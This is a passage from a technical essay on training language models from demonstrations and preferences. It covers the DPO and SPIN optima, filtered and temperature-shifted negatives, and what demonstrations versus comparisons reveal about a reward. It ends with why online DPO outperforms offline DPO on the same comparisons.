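$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

SPIN's theorem is the special case in which the old model is both the reference and the source of the negatives. The general result requires the two responses in a pair to be independent given the prompt, but it does not need the Bradley–Terry model. Demonstration pairs meet the independence condition, but judged pairs do not. In the earlier example with a perfect judge, good answers made up 36% of the winners and 4% of the losers. If the general result applied, training with β at 1 would multiply the odds of a good answer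 by 13.5. But a bad answer never beats a good one in the judged pairs, so the actual loss keeps falling as those odds grow without limit.

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and only the chosen distribution remains, so DPO is exact imitation. With a different β or another source of rejected responses, DPO can take the model beyond the chosen responses. Suppose the reference model gives good answers 60% of the time, the chosen responses are good 50% of the time, and a weaker model's rejected responses are good 30% of the time. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model to 50%. The odds of a good answer are 2.3 times as high among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, so DPO with β at 1 would multiply the model's odds by 2.3 and raise it to 78%. This could explain results like Olmo 3's, where DPO improved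 the model although SFT on the same chosen responses made it worse.

The same arithmetic amplifies the stronger model's faults. If 10% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones contain an invented citation, a reference model that invents citations 10% of the time will end up inventing them 19% of the time. The ratio includes every difference between the two sources, including those unrelated to quality.

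Pan and colleagues conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. Their formula supports this only in the exact-imitation case. They note that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a power between 10 and 33.

Without a logistic loss or another safeguard, nothing limits how far foreign negatives push the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the plain update moves the model as far as possible from the distribution that produced the negatives and eventually makes it degenerate. Weighting each negative by $\pi_\theta(y)/q(y)$ restores the cancellation in principle, because the penalty is then 1 for every response. However, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that these weights become unstable as $\pi_\theta$ and $q$ diverge.

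### Fresh negatives with unequal weights

Suppose the negatives come from the current model at every step but the loss is still logistic and the reference model stays frozen. The weight then depends on the negative's implicit reward. Pan and colleagues' small-β approximation treats the result as SFT with a KL penalty, but their Theorem 4.3 also gives the exact stopping point. At that point, the trained model is itself the source of the rejected responses. Setting $\pi_l=\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ and solving gives

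$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}.$$

The model ends up between the data and the reference model. In the three-response example with β at 0.1, its probabilities are 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21, which is close to the data. With stale negatives and the same β, the probabilities at the exact minimum are 0.92, 0.07 and 0.001. Fresh negatives therefore matter far more in this example than equal weights.

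### Filtered negatives

If the developer keeps only wrong answers as negatives, their average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf 1[y\text{ is wrong}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_{y\text{ wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta P(\text{error}).$$

The sum no longer covers all responses, so it may not equal one and its gradient may not be zero. Lowering the log-probability of these samples lowers the model's error rate. Zhu and colleagues meet the remaining sampling condition by sampling their training responses at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

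Any filter has a similar effect, even one added for convenience. If the pipeline discards samples longer than 500 tokens, the remaining negatives lower the probability of short answers, and the model learns to write longer ones. Dropping pairs whose sample is identical to the demonstration is harmless because those pairs have no gradient.

How the developer replaces the discarded samples also matters. Sampling until the model makes a mistake gives the gradient of $\log P(\text{error})$, which is the original gradient divided by the error rate. For a prompt that the model gets wrong 1% of the time, the negative term becomes a hundred times larger, so easy prompts have much more influence than they would if the developer skipped the right answers.

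In experiments, the benefit of training on wrong answers alone varies. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that it kept outputs varied, but on Qwen2.5-7B-MATH it matched a standard algorithm only when the model had 32 attempts per problem. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on wrong answers alone works in domains where a model is already strong, while training on right answers alone does better where the model is weak. As in the MATH experiments, this contrast must come from finite samples or from details of the algorithms, because the expected updates are the same. For instance, when almost every answer is wrong, lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly raises the probability of other wrong answers, and a batch can easily contain no right answer whose probability could be raised.

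### Temperature and truncation

Developers often sample at a temperature $T$ other than 1, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalises. If a model gives "bus", "train" and "tram" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. "Bus" then appears too often among the negatives, and the negative term changes the three scores by about −0.18, +0.10 and +0.08. Sampling negatives at a temperature below 1 therefore flattens the model's distribution, and a temperature above 1 has the opposite effect.

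Under a linear loss, the SFT term and the negative term combine to give the update $p_{\text{data}}-q$, where $q$ is now the sampler's distribution. Training stops when the sampler's output matches the demonstrations, even though the model's own probabilities do not. This may be the better target for a developer who will deploy the model at the sampler's temperature.

Samplers also often exclude unlikely tokens. If the sampler keeps only "bus" and "train", "tram" never appears in a negative at this position, so the negative term raises its score by 0.1. If "tram" doesn't appear in the demonstrations either, the SFT term lowers its score by the same amount. The total change is zero, so training doesn't discourage the tokens that the sampler excludes. The developer may not notice until someone runs the model without the restriction.

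If the developer cuts responses off at a maximum length, the negative term still cancels for the tokens the model generated, because the zero-mean identity applies after every prefix. The cancellation fails if the developer discards the unfinished responses or adds an end-of-text token that the model did not produce.

### Negatives from a flawed prompt

Negatives can also come from a prompted model. Guo and colleagues generated theirs by telling the model it was an unhelpful assistant, so $q$ is the prompted model's distribution. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the unprompted student and uses a flawed prompt to set the weights.

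The student first solves a mathematics problem. It then writes an instruction that describes a bad habit likely to spoil that solution, such as skipping a check. A frozen copy of the initial model computes the probability of each token in the student's solution twice, with the instruction ($\pi_{\text{neg}}$) and without it ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$). The difference determines a gate for each token $y_t$:

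$$G_t=\max\big(0,\;\pi_{\text{neg}}(y_t)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big).$$

A token that the bad habit makes more likely has a positive gate, and training lowers its probability. The loss for each token is

$$L_t=\frac{G_t}{2-\pi_\theta(y_t)}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)},$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.01. The second term holds the student near the initial model. No step uses a correct answer or a judge.

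The negatives are on-policy, but their weights are unequal for two reasons. The gate differs between tokens, and the penalty's gradient multiplies it by $\pi_\theta/(2-\pi_\theta)^2$. This factor is 0.97 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.03 for one with probability 0.1. Even with the same gate for every token, training would therefore lower likely tokens more than unlikely ones and flatten the distribution. (Near-certain tokens such as punctuation still barely move, because the softmax makes their probabilities hard to change. The effect on a token's own score is greatest at a probability of two thirds.)

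Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems without the answers. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion and 6.0 for the 8-billion. A competing method, which trained the model to imitate what it would produce if it could see the correct solution, gained 0.3 to 1.1 points.

The content of the flawed prompt seems to matter little. On four of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 7.8 points with instructions based on its current solutions and 7.3 with instructions based on the question alone. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article worked nearly as well, though instructions based on outdated solutions did worse. An irrelevant article contains no information about reasoning errors, so most of the gain probably doesn't come from identifying specific flaws.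 The method may penalise tokens whose probability changes easily with context, or flatten an overconfident distribution.

Changes in the model's behaviour fit the second possibility. Words such as "wait", which often come before the model rechecks a step, rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per response. Qwen3 models already have a "thinking" mode that produces long, self-correcting solutions. The main experiments switched it off, but training may have brought some of that behaviour back. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B on wrong answers alone. Its first-attempt accuracy on MATH reached 94.0% without thinking mode, close to the original model's 94.5% with it. However, Pei and colleagues' method also beat its competitors with thinking mode on, so recovering that mode can't be the whole explanation.

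Without the term that holds the student near the initial model, the student drifted away and training collapsed after about 120 steps. By then, the gate no longer picked out useful tokens, because it depends on how a frozen model responds to text the student generates.

### A separate scorer

With a separate reward model, as in Li and colleagues' RFT, the negative term generally does not cancel, because the scores are not normalised. But the full gradient is the average reward gradient over demonstrations minus the average over the language model's samples. This difference is zero when the language model matches the data, so the target is still imitation.

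A scorer with limited capacity makes the imitation coarser. Suppose it can only distinguish the first of the three responses from the other two. Training on its scores would move the old model's probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first response then has the right frequency, while the other two keep their old ratio.

### Noise from finite samples

Even when all the other conditions hold, the negative term doesn't average to exactly zero over a finite batch. In reinforcement learning, the standard technique of subtracting a baseline from each reward also adds a term with zero mean, but there the term reduces noise. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes a common baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

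For the model that answers correctly 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update to the right answer's score has a mean of 0.16 and a variance of 0.10. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 from the reward leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the variance to 0.06. The variance falls because the baseline term and the original term use the same sample, so their fluctuations partly offset each other.

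In a demonstration pair, the negative is independent of the demonstration, so nothing offsets its fluctuations. Using one negative per demonstration doubles the variance near the end of training, as it does in energy-based models.

The optimiser can turn this extra noise into smaller steps. SPIN uses RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent root-mean-square size of the gradient. Where noise dominates the gradient, doubling the variance makes the average step about 29% smaller, as a lower learning rate would. In another setting, *Zero Collapse* (2026) found that a baseline made training much steadier with plain gradient descent at a moderate learning rate, but made much less difference with adaptive step sizes.

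More negatives per demonstration should reduce the noise, and *SPACE* tested this with one, three and seven. After the first iteration, the average scores were 50.2, 51.3 and 51.1, respectively. By the third, all three settings scored about 51.8. Generation and training took 18.4 hours per iteration with seven negatives per demonstration, compared with 4.0 hours with one.

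## What demonstrations and comparisons each reveal about a reward

The labels on demonstration pairs record only who wrote each response, not which one a judge preferred. To find out what such labels could teach a model, we can set aside batch sizes and optimisers and ask how much of the reward someone could work out from unlimited demonstrations, unlimited judged comparisons, or unlimited pairs with these labels.

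### Reading a reward from choices

Suppose a demonstrator gives each response with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(c\,r(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(c\,r(x,y')\big)}.$$

Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational, and $c$ the rationality coefficient. At $c=0$ the person chooses at random, and at a very large $c$ almost always gives the best response. (Papers on reward learning usually write β for this coefficient, but it corresponds to 1/β in DPO.)

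For two responses to the same prompt, the denominator cancels:

$$\log p(y_1\mid x)-\log p(y_2\mid x)=c\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

A Bradley–Terry judge with the same coefficient prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the same log-odds. If $c$ is 1 and the reward of $y_1$ is one unit higher, the judge picks $y_1$ 73% of the time, and $y_1$ makes up 73% of the demonstrations that are either $y_1$ or $y_2$. With enough data of either kind, a learner can estimate the reward gap between any two responses. But neither kind reveals a constant added to every reward, or distinguishes a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with mild ones, because only the product of $c$ and the reward gap affects the data.

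*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains the resemblance by treating all feedback as a choice from a set of options. For a comparison, the options are the two responses shown, so the sum in the denominator has two terms. For a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done, so the sum is the full normalising constant. The same idea covers less obvious feedback. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen for it to stop rather than carry on.

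A choice can reveal more when it is made from a larger set of options. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to cross a grid with a rug in the middle. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, the robot learns to avoid the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, since they could have led it somewhere else. However, this inference depends on what else the person could have done, which the robot has to guess.

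### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward each source of data cannot detect. Their setting is an agent that moves between states and earns a reward at each step. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and each token is a step. If we ignore discounting (giving less weight to later rewards), their results for complete responses come down to this:

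| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from someone who always gives a best response | Any change that leaves the same responses best |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Adding a constant to all responses to a prompt, which can differ between prompts |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons within each prompt | The same |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons that also cross prompts | Adding one constant to all responses to all prompts |
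| Comparisons by a judge who never errs | Any change that keeps the responses in the same order |

None of these sources shows how a response's reward divides among its tokens.

Comparisons can reveal more about a reward when the judge makes mistakes. An error-free judge picks the better response whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so the choices don't show the size of the gap. A Bradley–Terry judge errs more often when the gap is small, so the error rate measures it. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

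Real errors may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. When the reward gap is 10, such a judge picks the better response only 95% of the time. A learner that assumed a pure Bradley–Terry judge would infer a gap of 2.9.

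Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are enough to find the best behaviour in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons can be insufficient when outcomes depend on chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe action is better if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free judge of outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so the ranking doesn't show which action is better.

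In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) calculate the worst loss that the remaining ambiguity could cause in a given use. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an error-free judge prefers one response to another. That preference is enough to choose between the two without any loss, but not to determine the size of the gap between their rewards. The guess that minimizes the worst-case error is 0.5, which could still be wrong by 0.5.

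### What the judge is assumed to judge

The standard approach assumes that a judge prefers whichever piece of behaviour earned more reward while it lasted. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available decisions, which is called regret. For example, they compare a car speeding towards a brick wall, just before the crash, with a car that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The speeding car has earned more reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the other car's driving.

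Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had learned the rewards of a simple delivery game before judging clips of it. The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the standard model. Guessing would give 0.69, so neither model predicted individual answers very well. They also prove that, if judges follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour. The standard model lacks this guarantee. Under that model, for example, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but can turn a task of reaching a goal quickly into one of never reaching it.

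The two models agree on complete responses to the same prompt, because both responses start from the same point and nothing follows them. They can disagree when the conversation continues. Suppose a judge prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer. Under the standard model, this preference implies that asking the question is rewarding in itself, so a language model trained on that reward might keep asking questions. Under the regret model, it implies only that the question was the best move at that point.

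Judges may also have conflicting goals. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats such an answer as evidence of conflicting goals, such as speed and safety. This uses more of what the judge knows but makes the reward harder to recover. Adding a constant is no longer the only change to the reward that leaves the comparisons the same, and the loss function is no longer convex, so training may settle on a poor solution.

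### Skill, habit and missing failures

Demonstrations and comparisons no longer give matching information about a reward if the demonstrator could not have produced some of the responses, or did not choose among them based on reward alone.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a behavior that people lacked the skill to demonstrate. They wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to perform backflips. The researchers watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair. They made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and through RLHF the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Contractors who knew nothing about the method judged most of the paper's other robot tasks.

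Demonstrating the flip would have meant controlling the robot's joints moment by moment. A video can avoid this problem because it shows the movement without the joint commands that produce it. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes teaching a simulated agent to backflip from one video and human ratings.

Something similar can happen with text. Suppose a prompt has a poor response with reward 0, a decent one with reward 1 and an excellent one with reward 3, but the demonstrator cannot write the excellent one. With $c = 1$, the demonstrations are 73% decent and 27% poor. A learner who assumes that all three were available will conclude that the excellent response is the worst, because it never appears in the demonstrations. A judge who compares the excellent response with the decent one prefers the excellent one 88% of the time,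 but someone other than the demonstrator, such as the model, has to write it first.

Habits distort demonstrations in another way. Let $h(y)$ be how often the demonstrator would give a response if all rewards were equal. The demonstrations then follow

$$p(y\mid x)\propto h(y)\,\exp\big(c\,r(x,y)\big),$$

which has the same form as the solution to the RLHF problem, with habits in place of the reference model. If two openings are equally good but the demonstrator uses one four times as often, a learner who ignores habits will infer a reward gap of 1.4. More demonstrations will not correct this, because they contain the same habit.

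*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a study suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. A car that imitated its owner perfectly would therefore drive too aggressively for the owner's taste. People who compare two drives have biases too, but they can prefer the more timid one without having to drive that way themselves.

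Good demonstrators also leave out most bad responses. Suppose the best response has reward 0 and two bad ones have rewards of −10 and −12. If $c = 1$, the −10 response appears about once in 22,000 demonstrations and the −12 response about once in 160,000. Ten thousand demonstrations will probably include neither, so they can't show which is worse. A judge comparing the two picks the −10 response 88% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would be enough to tell them apart.

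The advantage of comparisons is that we can choose which responses to compare. With a chain of responses, each two units better than the last, we can measure a reward gap of 10 units in five steps by comparing neighbors. Comparing each bad response directly with the best one would help much less, since the best one would win almost every time.

However, a judge can only assess what appears in the pairs. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

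### Bits per demonstration and bits per comparison

Bıyık and colleagues point out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip. It carries the full bit only if the learner considers both choices equally likely beforehand and the judge never errs. If the learner knows that two responses are one unit apart but not which is better, a Bradley–Terry judge with $c$ at 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time, so its choice carries only 0.16 bits. With a gap of three units, the choice carries 0.72 bits.

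A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because it is a choice from more options. If one of 1,000 possible responses is the best and the demonstrator always gives it, one demonstration provides about 10 bits. A paragraph of text contains many more bits, but most of them reflect the writer's wording, habits and knowledge. A learner can't easily separate these from preferences.

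Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, found that demonstrations are not always more informative than comparisons, even when the person is equally rational in giving both. In their simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations were more informative at high values of the rationality coefficient, and comparisons were more informative at low values. A careless demonstrator picks almost at random from a large set of options, most of which may be irrelevant to what the learner needs to know, while a comparison can be restricted to two relevant options.

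In a small example of the reversal, a prompt has 100 possible responses, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. The learner knows that the response with reward 1 is among four particular responses, but not which one it is. It can ask for a demonstration or for a comparison between two of the four.

| Rationality coefficient | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
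| 10 | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |

The learner also needs a rough estimate of how rational the person is. Ghosal and colleagues show that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality coefficient rises. Assuming too low a coefficient does less harm, because the learner only stays uncertain for longer. In a study with seven people, estimating each person's coefficient improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers had deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery, so the study shows the effect of a difficult interface and doesn't establish that demonstrations are generally less reliable.

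Using both kinds of feedback often works better than using one. Bıyık and colleagues start with demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward, then choose comparisons that target what remains uncertain. They prove that this order gives at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a learner who already has a rough idea of the reward can choose more informative comparisons. Jeon and colleagues likewise found in simulations that demonstrations were the better choice early and comparisons later.

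These results support the usual practice of running SFT before preference training. They don't conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding, because the proof takes the number of demonstrations as given. If the demonstrator is careless enough, the learner may do better to ask for comparisons from the start.

### Labels that only record the author

Nobody chose between the two responses in a demonstration pair, even though the pair looks like a comparison. The closest feedback that Jeon and colleagues discuss is an improvement, where a person sees what a robot does and supplies a better version. The person could have left the robot's version alone, so the change is evidence that they prefer their own. By contrast, the person who wrote a demonstration usually never saw the model's response, and may have written it before the model existed.

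To see what the label does depend on, suppose someone shuffles each pair and the learner has to work out which response is the demonstration. By the same pair-counting that gave SPIN's optimum, the log-odds that it is $y_1$ are

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the "reward" in that fit is the log ratio of the demonstrator's probability of giving a response to the model's. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $c=1$, this log ratio equals $r(x,y)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ plus a constant, so it changes whenever the model changes, even though the real reward stays the same.

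Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response whose rewards differ by one unit, so the demonstrator gives the good one 73% of the time. The table covers the pairs that contain one good and one bad response.

| How often the model gives the good response | Good response is the demonstration | A judge prefers the good response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 23% | 73% |

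The labels are random when the model matches the demonstrator, and when the model is better, most pairs with one good and one bad response have the good one labeled as rejected. A learner who knows the model's probabilities can correct for this by adding $\log\pi_\theta$ to the reward inferred from the labels, as the DPO loss does when β is 1 and the current model is the reference. This recovers the log-probability of each response under the demonstrator, which the demonstrations already show.

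Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this point, that anything computed from a source of data inherits all of its ambiguity. If two rewards lead to the same demonstrations, they also lead to the same demonstration pairs, whichever model supplies the negatives. In the example where the demonstrator could not write one of the responses, the demonstrations would be the same whether that response had a reward of 3 or −3. If the model wrote it, the label would mark it as rejected in both cases. But a judge would prefer it to the decent response 88% of the time if its reward were 3 and 2% of the time if it were −3.

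A developer may still have good reason to think that the demonstrations are mostly better than the model's responses, much as Geng and colleagues had good reason to rank responses by model size. But this is a single belief about the whole dataset, which the developer held before making any pairs, and making more pairs does not add to it. A judge would have to compare the responses within each pair to find where the belief is wrong.

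The argument no longer applies if the demonstrator reads the model's response before writing a new one or editing it. The pair then records an improvement, and the demonstrator's decision to change the model's response is a judgment about that response.

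## Why training can gain without new information

After fitting a reward model to human comparisons, a developer can use it to label new samples from the language model. Training on these samples is called online training, while offline training uses only the original comparisons. The new labels add no new human judgments, because the reward model was fitted to the same comparisons used in offline training.

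Swamy and colleagues point out that online training should therefore have no advantage. Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let $r$ be the judges' true reward, $D$ the comparisons, and $M$ any model that a learner computes from $D$. Then

$$I(r;M)\le I(r;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Fitting a reward model can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any, and sampling from the language model adds only random numbers. Yet online methods have repeatedly beaten offline ones in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons.

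The inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the comparisons. A practical method may extract much less, so online training can do better if offline training leaves some of the information unused.

### When a reward model changes nothing

Every language model defines a reward, namely the log-probability it gives to a response. Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model because it is a sum over tokens. A global reward model reads the whole response and outputs one number. Their Theorem 2.2 assumes that the two kinds can express the same functions. (Log-probabilities can't take arbitrary values, but adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt turns any reward into a log-probability, and Bradley–Terry ignores such constants.)

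Fitting either kind to the comparisons then means minimising the same loss over the same functions, so both give the same answer, $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning next looks for the policy (the language model, seen as something that chooses responses) with the highest expected reward plus entropy $H$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi)=\max_\pi\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

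The solution is $\hat\pi$, the model that direct training would have found. For example, if judges prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, direct training gives A four times the probability of B. A reward model learns to score A higher than B by $\ln 4$, and reinforcement learning on that reward produces the same four-to-one odds.

Theorem 2.3 adds a reference model, which makes the direct method DPO. With β at 1, if the reference model gives A 30% and B 70%, both routes multiply A's odds by four and raise its probability to 63%. This theorem also assumes that the language model can represent the best policy overall. Both theorems assume exact optimisation, but they hold for any number of comparisons.

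### Online and offline DPO on the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in practice by training Pythia models to summarise forum posts. They started with SFT on human-written summaries, then ran offline DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, they added a linear layer to the SFT checkpoint and trained it on the same comparisons as a global reward model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the language model and used the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected responses. Both methods used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters.

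The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Starting from SFT, online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes with the same number of gradient steps. With 600 evaluation posts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the advantage is probably real, but the difference between the two online runs at 2.8B could easily be chance. To check that online training wasn't merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well the models fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.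 A round of online DPO improved this score too.

Only the training data changed, but they changed in more than one way. The online pairs contained the model's own summaries, and the best and worst of 25 may differ more in quality than the two summaries in a typical human-labelled pair. The online runs also multiplied the model's token scores by ten before the softmax, to match a sampling temperature of 0.1. If the offline runs did not, online DPO had the further advantage of training a sharper distribution, closer to the one used in the evaluation at temperature 0.01.

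### Five rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before proposing their own. One is that the model's own samples are valuable in themselves. They reject this on theoretical grounds because the labels contain no new information and, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. This argument rules out new information, but some samples may still make the existing information easier to use.

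Another explanation is that online training keeps the model closer to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues reply that both their methods used the same regulariser, and that some successful methods have no reference model. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because DPO measures changes in probability only on the responses it trains on. The same formula therefore restrains the model on other models' summaries in the offline runs and on its own summaries in the online runs.

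Online training might also make optimisation easier, in the way that extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even though the original squares already determine the solution. If so, more machine-labelled pairs should help. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one.

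A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from pairs of the SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. The table compares the 1.4B results.

| Comparisons | Offline DPO | Online DPO from SFT | Online DPO from offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, many models' summaries | 49.7 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
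| GPT-4o labels, the SFT model's summaries | 56.8 | 58.8 | 65.2 |

They emphasise that online DPO still added 8.4 points on top of offline DPO, so varied data can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison has no second epoch of offline DPO to control for the extra training. When both methods started from SFT, the online advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. We would expect this if much of the original advantage came from training on the model's own responses, but the labeller also changed, so the experiment can't settle whether it did.

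The fifth explanation, which the evidence supports, is that global reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. On held-out human comparisons, the likelihood was 0.593 for the 1.4B global reward model, 0.567 for a local one and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward, where guessing would give 0.5. The order was the same at 2.8B. Likelihood depends partly on whether a model is overconfident, but the global reward model was also the best at choosing among many sampled summaries, which depends only on ranking. Swamy and colleagues didn't reject this explanation, but they wanted to know why two models with the same data and starting point would generalise differently.

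### Easier to check than to write

Swamy and colleagues explain the gain by the generation–verification gap, meaning that for many problems recognising a good solution is easier than producing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. They propose that the reward for summaries is similarly simpler than the policy that earns it, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones.

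Suppose a policy picks one of eight possible responses to each of 100 prompts. There are $8^{100}=2^{300}$ such policies. A comparison carries at most one bit, so identifying the best policy takes at least 300 comparisons. If we know that the judge follows one of 16 simple rules, such as preferring the shortest accurate response, only 16 policies can be best, and four comparisons might be enough. Fewer comparisons are needed because we assumed that the rule is simple, even though each comparison carries no more information than before.

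Theorem 3.1 expresses this narrowing formally. Let $R_{\text{sim}}$ be any set of simple reward models, and let $\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})$ be the set of policies that are optimal for one of them, again counting entropy. Fitting a reward model from $R_{\text{sim}}$ and then applying reinforcement learning gives

$$\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})}\;\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\log\pi(y_w^i\mid x^i)-\log\pi(y_l^i\mid x^i)\Big),$$

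provided the language model can represent all the policies in $\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})$. This is maximum likelihood on the comparisons, as in direct training, but over a smaller set of policies. An offline method that searched the same set would do equally well. The difficulty is that nobody knows how to impose the restriction on a language model's parameters directly, while fitting a reward model first imposes it automatically.

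The theorem does not show that the true reward is simple or that training will find a simple reward model. It also seems to conflict with the earlier equivalence, since a reward can be converted into a policy and back. Swamy and colleagues respond that the conversion is much harder in one direction. Consider the score a language model gives to the next token $a$ after a partial response $s$. For the optimal policy, this score is

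$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{beginning with}\,s,a}\exp\big(r(x,y)\big),$$

up to a constant. It depends on the reward of every possible continuation. To choose its first word well, a model needs to know what all the summaries starting with that word are worth, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished summary in front of it. DPO learns the token scores directly, so it has to learn the harder function.

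### Small reward models and two-word summaries

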